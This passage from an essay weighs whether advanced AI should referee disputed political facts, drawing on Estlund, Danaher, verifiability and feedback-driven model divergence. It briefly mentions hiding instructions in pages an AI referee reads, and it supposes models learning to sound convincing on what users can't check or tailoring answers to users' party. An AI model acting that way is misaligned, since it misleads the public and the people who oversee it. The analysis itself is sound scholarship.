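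| Safeguard | Who appointed the arbiter? | Who can check it? | Who can appeal? | Who bears its errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced approval | No change | Anyone who can survey both camps | No change | The side with the facts, if the answer is evasive |
| Developers' neutrality tests | No change | Outsiders, if the developer publishes the test | No change | No change |
| Appeal with reasons | No change, though outsiders could choose the reviewer | A reviewer with access to the records | The losing side | The operator, if it must compensate people |
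| Shared appointment | Both camps | Each camp's own members | Depends on the rules | Members may lose their seats, even for correct rulings |
| Citizen panel | Citizens, if they choose the model | Anyone, if the rules are public | Nobody in a single case, but people could petition to change a rule | No change |
| Evidence only, or abstention | No change | Anyone who can follow the evidence | No change | Fewer people suffer wrong rulings, but those who needed an answer go without |
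| Independent audit | No change | Auditors and their readers | No change | The operator's reputation suffers if auditors can publish |

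## What would change if advanced AI became society's referee?

It is easy to argue against giving today's automated arbiters more power because auditors and journalists have found so many mistakes in their rulings. It would be harder to refuse an AI that got more rulings right than any human panel, cost a few cents per dispute, and had no bet, salary or seat in parliament to protect. Within minutes, it could read every tally sheet from an election and compare every photograph with older images.

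In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google think advanced AI could serve as an "epistemic backstop" that flags errors in political debate as they happen. It could also help the weaker side in a dispute. A layperson facing a lawyer or a broker could have an AI explain the jargon, look for conflicts of interest and suggest questions. A small political party with no legal team could presumably use one to contest a vote count.

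Such a referee might also be fairer than people. It could apply the same burden of proof to every case, which UMA's voters failed to do. Testers could run the same dispute a thousand times with the parties' names swapped, which nobody can do with a human judge. The system could also hear and answer the objections of each of a million disappointed voters, giving them something closer to the hearing that Tyler's litigants valued than any human institution could.

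If an AI referee makes fewer mistakes than a human panel, rejecting it would harm the people affected by the extra mistakes. For example, if the panel gets 5% of rulings wrong and the AI gets 1% wrong, keeping the panel for 10,000 disputes would lead to 400 more wrong rulings.

### Should people believe a more accurate system?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the view that a reliable AI's output should replace a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. The main argument for this view appeals to the system's track record and derives from Raz's theory of authority. Suppose an AI is right about yes-or-no questions 99% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 20.6% of questions, and the AI is right in about 96% of those disagreements. If the person follows their own judgement in a random tenth of the disagreements,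 instead of always deferring, their error rate rises from 1% to 2.9%.

Lange still rejects the view, partly because people sometimes know things the system doesn't. A Venezuelan poll worker who watched the machine print its results sheet has evidence that may never have reached any website. But an AI's reputation for accuracy could lead the poll worker to assume it had already considered the sheet. The AI also gives few signs that it might be wrong, such as the hesitation that might make a patient doubt a doctor.

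Under Lange's alternative, people defer by default unless the question lies outside the area where testers have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system probably lacks. People following this rule could defer a lot to an AI that reads X-rays. They would defer much less on contested political facts, where at least one of the exceptions will usually apply.

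### What makes the expert boss?

Believing an answer is different from letting it settle the matter for everyone. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know more of them than others. According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he denies only that knowing more justifies authority over those who know less. Estlund calls this inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

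Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, puts the objection this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than a patient about surgery, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs another source. Writing about the *expert/boss fallacy* in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund asks readers to imagine that Catholics are right about what the law should be. If being right were enough to justify imposing laws, Catholics could impose theirs on everyone else, and if they were powerful, nobody else would have to agree that they were right.

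Estlund's remedy is to require that a claim to expertise be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. It need not be acceptable to the crazy or the vicious. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard reasons why claims to rule based on greater competence fail such a test: reasonable people disagree about who is more competent, and a competent group may have biases it doesn't know about. Both reasons apply to an AI, and a losing side can reasonably worry about a bias nobody has thought to test for.

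Accuracy still matters in Estlund's theory. A coin toss is fair, but nobody would think it had the authority of an election. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, so jailers may not free convicts they believe are innocent. Verdicts have this authority partly because trials visibly tend to get things right, through evidence, cross-examination and deliberation. An AI referee could in principle earn authority the same way, but only if both camps could see that it was accurate.

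Critics reply that hardly any institution, democracy included, would satisfy every reasonable person. Much depends on who counts as reasonable, and in a bitter dispute each camp would like to exclude the other. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose reply to Estlund is the subject of Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that incompetence can disqualify people from power even if competence doesn't entitle anyone to it. That is a good reason to take disputes away from an electoral council that hides its records, but it doesn't settle who should decide them instead.

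### Aren't experts in charge already?

People trust pilots, pharmacists and engineers every day without following their reasoning, but they choose different experts. *Authority and Expertise*, a paper in political philosophy, argues that citizens of a diverse society either have no reason to obey experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains general authority over everybody. Everyday trust in experts therefore supports having many advisers much more than it supports having a single AI referee, even an accurate one, whose rulings also bind people who would never have chosen it.

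A better reply to Estlund is that a ruling on fact isn't a ruling on policy. Estlund worries about experts who make laws and enforce them, but a system that reports who got more votes commands nobody and needs no moral wisdom. This reply works well for a question like how many people voted in a certain town, but less well when a rule attaches power to the answer. Whoever decides who won a presidential election also decides, in effect, who commands the army. And a ruling on whether a raid was an "invasion" includes a choice of definition, which is closer to making policy than to measuring something.

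### Rulings nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal scholar John Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part.

Danaher's model is Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but workers can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks that when a system exercises public power, people must be able to examine the factors behind a decision as well as know the system's general purpose.

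Danaher doubts the obvious remedies. Human reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and if a few specialists can, they become a new elite whom everyone else has to trust. Giving each citizen a personal AI to interpret the official one only moves that trust to whoever built the personal AI, and it may also deepen people's dependence on AI. In chess teams that paired a person with a computer, top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine. Yet he doesn't recommend blocking such systems, since they may be more accurate than officials and less prone to unconscious prejudice.

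Abiri's article predates chatbots that write out their reasons, which makes his second premise less secure. He notes that even correct decisions look arbitrary when a system can't justify them in terms people understand. A language model can always offer a justification, but it may not be what produced the ruling. Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI should also state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. An AI that ruled for González might state that its conclusion would change if the electoral council published authentic station results that contradicted the opposition's sheets. The losing side could then look for those results without knowing how the model works.

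*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues against Danaher that opacity doesn't remove legitimacy by itself, but does when it leads to violations of what the public is owed. Mathematics supports this argument, because mathematicians have accepted results from AI systems that nobody fully understands.

### Why mathematicians didn't have to trust the AI

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts how he announced it in a casual post on X.

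The conjecture is about maps that move each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to another point using polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. Alpöge's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo that, since it would have to send one point back to two places.

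Anyone can check this by hand. The last of the map's three formulas is

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*,

which gives 0 at the first point and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second. The other two formulas and the determinant take longer but need only school algebra and some calculus. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a post on his blog What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the check "an extremely quick verification", although a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

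Cook (2026) reports in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that a Claude model helped find a counterexample to a conjecture. A day or two after the result was announced, another mathematician asked Claude whether most experts had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that the premise was wrong because nobody had found a counterexample. If mathematicians had used Claude as their referee, they would have rejected the new result. The outdated answer did no harm because they could do the calculation themselves.

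Even with a machine-checked proof, people must still confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. That is easy for the Jacobian conjecture because mathematicians agree on the definitions, but most of a dispute over a "permanent peace deal" would be about whether the formal definition matches what people meant by the term.

### Which political facts can outsiders check?

Vote counts come closest to the mathematical case. If officials publish the results sheet from each polling station, anybody can add up the totals. Checking that the sheets are genuine requires a separate comparison with copies held by party agents. If officials had altered 10% of the sheets, comparing those from 30 randomly chosen stations would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one alteration. These checks work the same way whether a clerk, a company or an AI did the count.

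Published records, such as roll-call votes, court filings and signed treaties, offer a similar check. An AI would be useful there even to people who distrust it, because it could point them to the right page to read for themselves. But most bitter disputes go beyond what such records show.

| Question | What outsiders can check | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who won Venezuela's election? | Totals from the published sheets | Whether the sheets are genuine, if the council withholds its own |
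| Did the US and Iran sign a peace deal by 15 June? | The date on the signed text | Whether an announcement is as good as a signature |
| Did the US invade Venezuela? | When the troops came and went | What "invade" means |
| Who shelled the monastery in Kyiv? | The damage and where it occurred | Who fired, if the armies hold the best evidence |

An advanced AI might well be right about the last column more often than any person. But it couldn't prove its ruling to the losing side with a short calculation, so its authority there would depend on trust.

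### How one error becomes the record

When a newspaper gets an election wrong, its rivals have a reason to point that out. If chatbots, newsrooms, courts and betting markets all relied on the same model, they would all repeat its mistakes, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Greater accuracy could even increase the damage from errors if it led people to rely on the model more. If the error rate fell by 90% but 20 times as many decisions depended on each ruling, the number of decisions based on wrong rulings would double.

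An error could also reinforce itself. Suppose 60 reports of an event support the true account and 40 support a false one. The referee endorses the false account, and 50 news sites repeat the ruling. The next version of the model finds 90 sources for the false account and 60 for the true one, although nobody has found new evidence. If a court has also cited the ruling, the model may rank the court's judgment above the original witnesses.

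Marchal and colleagues describe a similar loop in which an AI mistakes a fictional story about a company's collapse for news and other systems spread it. They also cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. Tracking where each claim started would help, because a model could then count 50 repetitions of it as one source.

Rare information is at particular risk. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) explains that when models learn from model output, unusual content gradually drops out, and that this can happen across a group of models that train on one another's text. In politics, that content might be the account of the one villager who saw which army came first.

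People might not notice whether the rulings had improved. Participants in the experiments by He and colleagues already couldn't tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and a more capable model would presumably argue better for both. If its developer trained it on users' approval, it could learn to be convincing on the questions where users can't check the answer. Acceptance in surveys would then grow whether or not the rulings were better, so perceived legitimacy would no longer be a guide to normative legitimacy.

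Over time, fewer people might be able to check an AI's rulings. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) contrasts a page of search results, which encourages people to compare sources, with a chatbot's single answer, which does the comparing for them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who kept thinking about the reasoning.

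Institutions could also lose the skill of checking facts. Grok correctly identified the location of the Minab school footage when it could cite Factnameh's checks. If readers and donors decide that an AI has made such organisations unnecessary, society loses the people who gather the AI's evidence and could show that it was wrong. A society could switch off the AI in an afternoon, but it might need a decade to train new reporters and election observers.

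### When the referee is a party to the dispute

An AI company will sometimes have a large stake in how a disputed political fact is decided. Its own model may have caused an accident, or one candidate in a disputed election may have promised to break the company up. A judge in that position would step aside for another judge, but a society with a single referee has no other referee to take the case. Such conflicts will become more common as AI companies grow, because more of politics will be about those companies.

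The government that licenses the company, or buys from it, also has a stake in some rulings, such as whether its war is really over. A quiet change to the model could serve that interest, and could be made quickly. Brookings notes that when The New York Times put the same political questions to two versions of Grok, released in May and July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right.

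The more people accept a referee's rulings, the more there is to gain by corrupting it. Controlling the referee of a presidential election could win someone a country, while buying a vote on Polymarket wins them a bet. An attacker might need to succeed only once, on election night, and could buy the company, threaten its staff, pass a law or steal access to the system. Marchal and colleagues mention a cheaper method, hiding instructions in the pages the model reads.

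A losing side could also falsely claim that somebody had captured the referee. The public would find the claim hard to rule out, since the most capable attackers would leave few traces. Even a referee that nobody has captured therefore needs outsiders who can show this to the public.

### If each camp consults its own AI

Without a shared arbiter, people would still ask AI systems who won, but they would ask different ones. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) study how this divide could widen by itself in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. If Republicans and Democrats choose different models, and each company trains its model on its own users' feedback, the models diverge, which gives users more reason to choose the one that suits them.

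Some evidence supports the first step. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred in 71% of cases.

To test the second step, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users, 90% of them Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. They asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies gave different answers to 41% of the questions for one small model, 21% for another and 12% for a third. The differences leaned in the expected direction in every run. Gentler training of two of the models produced gaps of only 3–4%.

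A simulation with 5,000 users and four models then combined both steps. Each model has a political position *z*, with 0 as neutral, and the average feedback from its users is *f*. After each round, the model moves to

*z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*,

where *η* is how strongly it responds to users and *λ* is how strongly its developer pulls it back to neutral. If its audience stayed the same, it would stop moving when *η*(*f* − *z*) = *λz*, which gives

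*z* = *ηf* / (*η* + *λ*).

With the study's main values, 0.05 and 0.01, the model ends up 83% of the way from neutral to its users' position. Raising *λ* from 0.01 to 0.05 reduces that to 50%. In the full simulation the audiences shift too, so small initial differences can grow. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, most of the divergence disappeared.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence doesn't yet support a forecast. The simulated users followed their party's average opinions, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Nobody has shown that real users notice such differences and switch because of them. The survey questions were also about attitudes rather than facts.

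After a close election, each camp's AI might name that camp's candidate as the winner and cite sources. This could be worse than an ordinary disagreement, because losers' consent requires people to recognise that they lost, and both sides would think the other was refusing to accept a proven result.

Even if everyone used the same chatbot, they might not share an arbiter, because it could give different answers to users from different parties. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback labelled with the user's party. One of these models changed its answers to 19–24% of questions depending on whether the prompt described the user as a Democrat or a Republican.

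### One trusted referee or several?

Stray and colleagues would rather have one AI source that everyone trusts than several that hostile groups trust separately. They think the purpose of neutrality is to keep the confidence of both sides, as it is for a mediator. A shared answer also helps people coordinate. After an election, generals, tax officials and foreign governments all need to know whom the others will treat as president, and they can infer this from an answer that everyone has seen. But Stray and colleagues were studying disputes over values, and they ultimately call for "a number of" broadly trusted models.

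The case for several AI referees begins with the risks of having only one. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that if generative AI becomes central to how a society gets knowledge, it will largely set the baseline of public debate, so that even its critics argue within its framework. The paper cites a European ruling in a case against Italy that democracy requires diverse programme content, not just formal access to channels. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that people who rely on similar models will encounter fewer points of view. A second referee could also take cases in which the first has an interest. Attackers would have to corrupt most of the referees instead of one, though this would not stop a government that can give orders to all of them.

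Having several AI referees helps only if they are independent and people can't pick the one they like. Whether the opposing camps consult the same ones seems to matter most. Suppose both parties agreed in advance to have three independently built systems rule on the same question from the same evidence. If all three agreed, the losing side would find the ruling hard to dismiss. If they disagreed, the public would learn that the question was hard. There would be neither benefit if each system belonged to a different camp.

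If the systems split on election night, this arrangement produces no ruling, whereas a single referee would have given one. The parties would need to agree beforehand on which human institution decides in that case. Keeping the systems neutral would also be hard. Drawing all feedback from the whole population cut the gap between two copies of one small model from 32% to 4%, but rival companies have little reason to share their users' feedback. Somebody would also have to decide whose preferences count in the pool, which again raises the question of who appoints the referee.

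### Which lessons from today's systems carry over?

The error rates don't carry over to advanced AI. Most come from models that their makers have already replaced, and a system much better at reading evidence wouldn't mistake a 2026 school attack for one in 2014. UMA's problems with cheap tokens and voters with conflicts of interest are also largely specific to UMA, though some people will want to influence any referee.

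Findings about public acceptance apply only partly to an AI referee. In most experiments, people rated headlines or chatted with a bot for a few minutes and had little to lose. A ruling that ends a party's hope of governing would meet far more resistance. But people who have relied on AI for years may trust it more than those participants did.

Lessons that never depended on AI systems being weak should still apply to advanced ones. Somebody will still have to choose the sources, and owners will still be able to change their systems. If the people who wrote the contract never decided what "permanent" covered, no system can discover the answer, however intelligent it is.

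Better AI would also change which disputes remain. Suppose that 60 of every 100 disputes are about evidence and 40 are about sources, definitions or the burden of proof. If an advanced system settled 50 of the evidence disputes to everyone's satisfaction, the other 40 would make up four-fifths of the disputes still contested. Greater accuracy does little to justify a referee's rulings on disputes of that kind.
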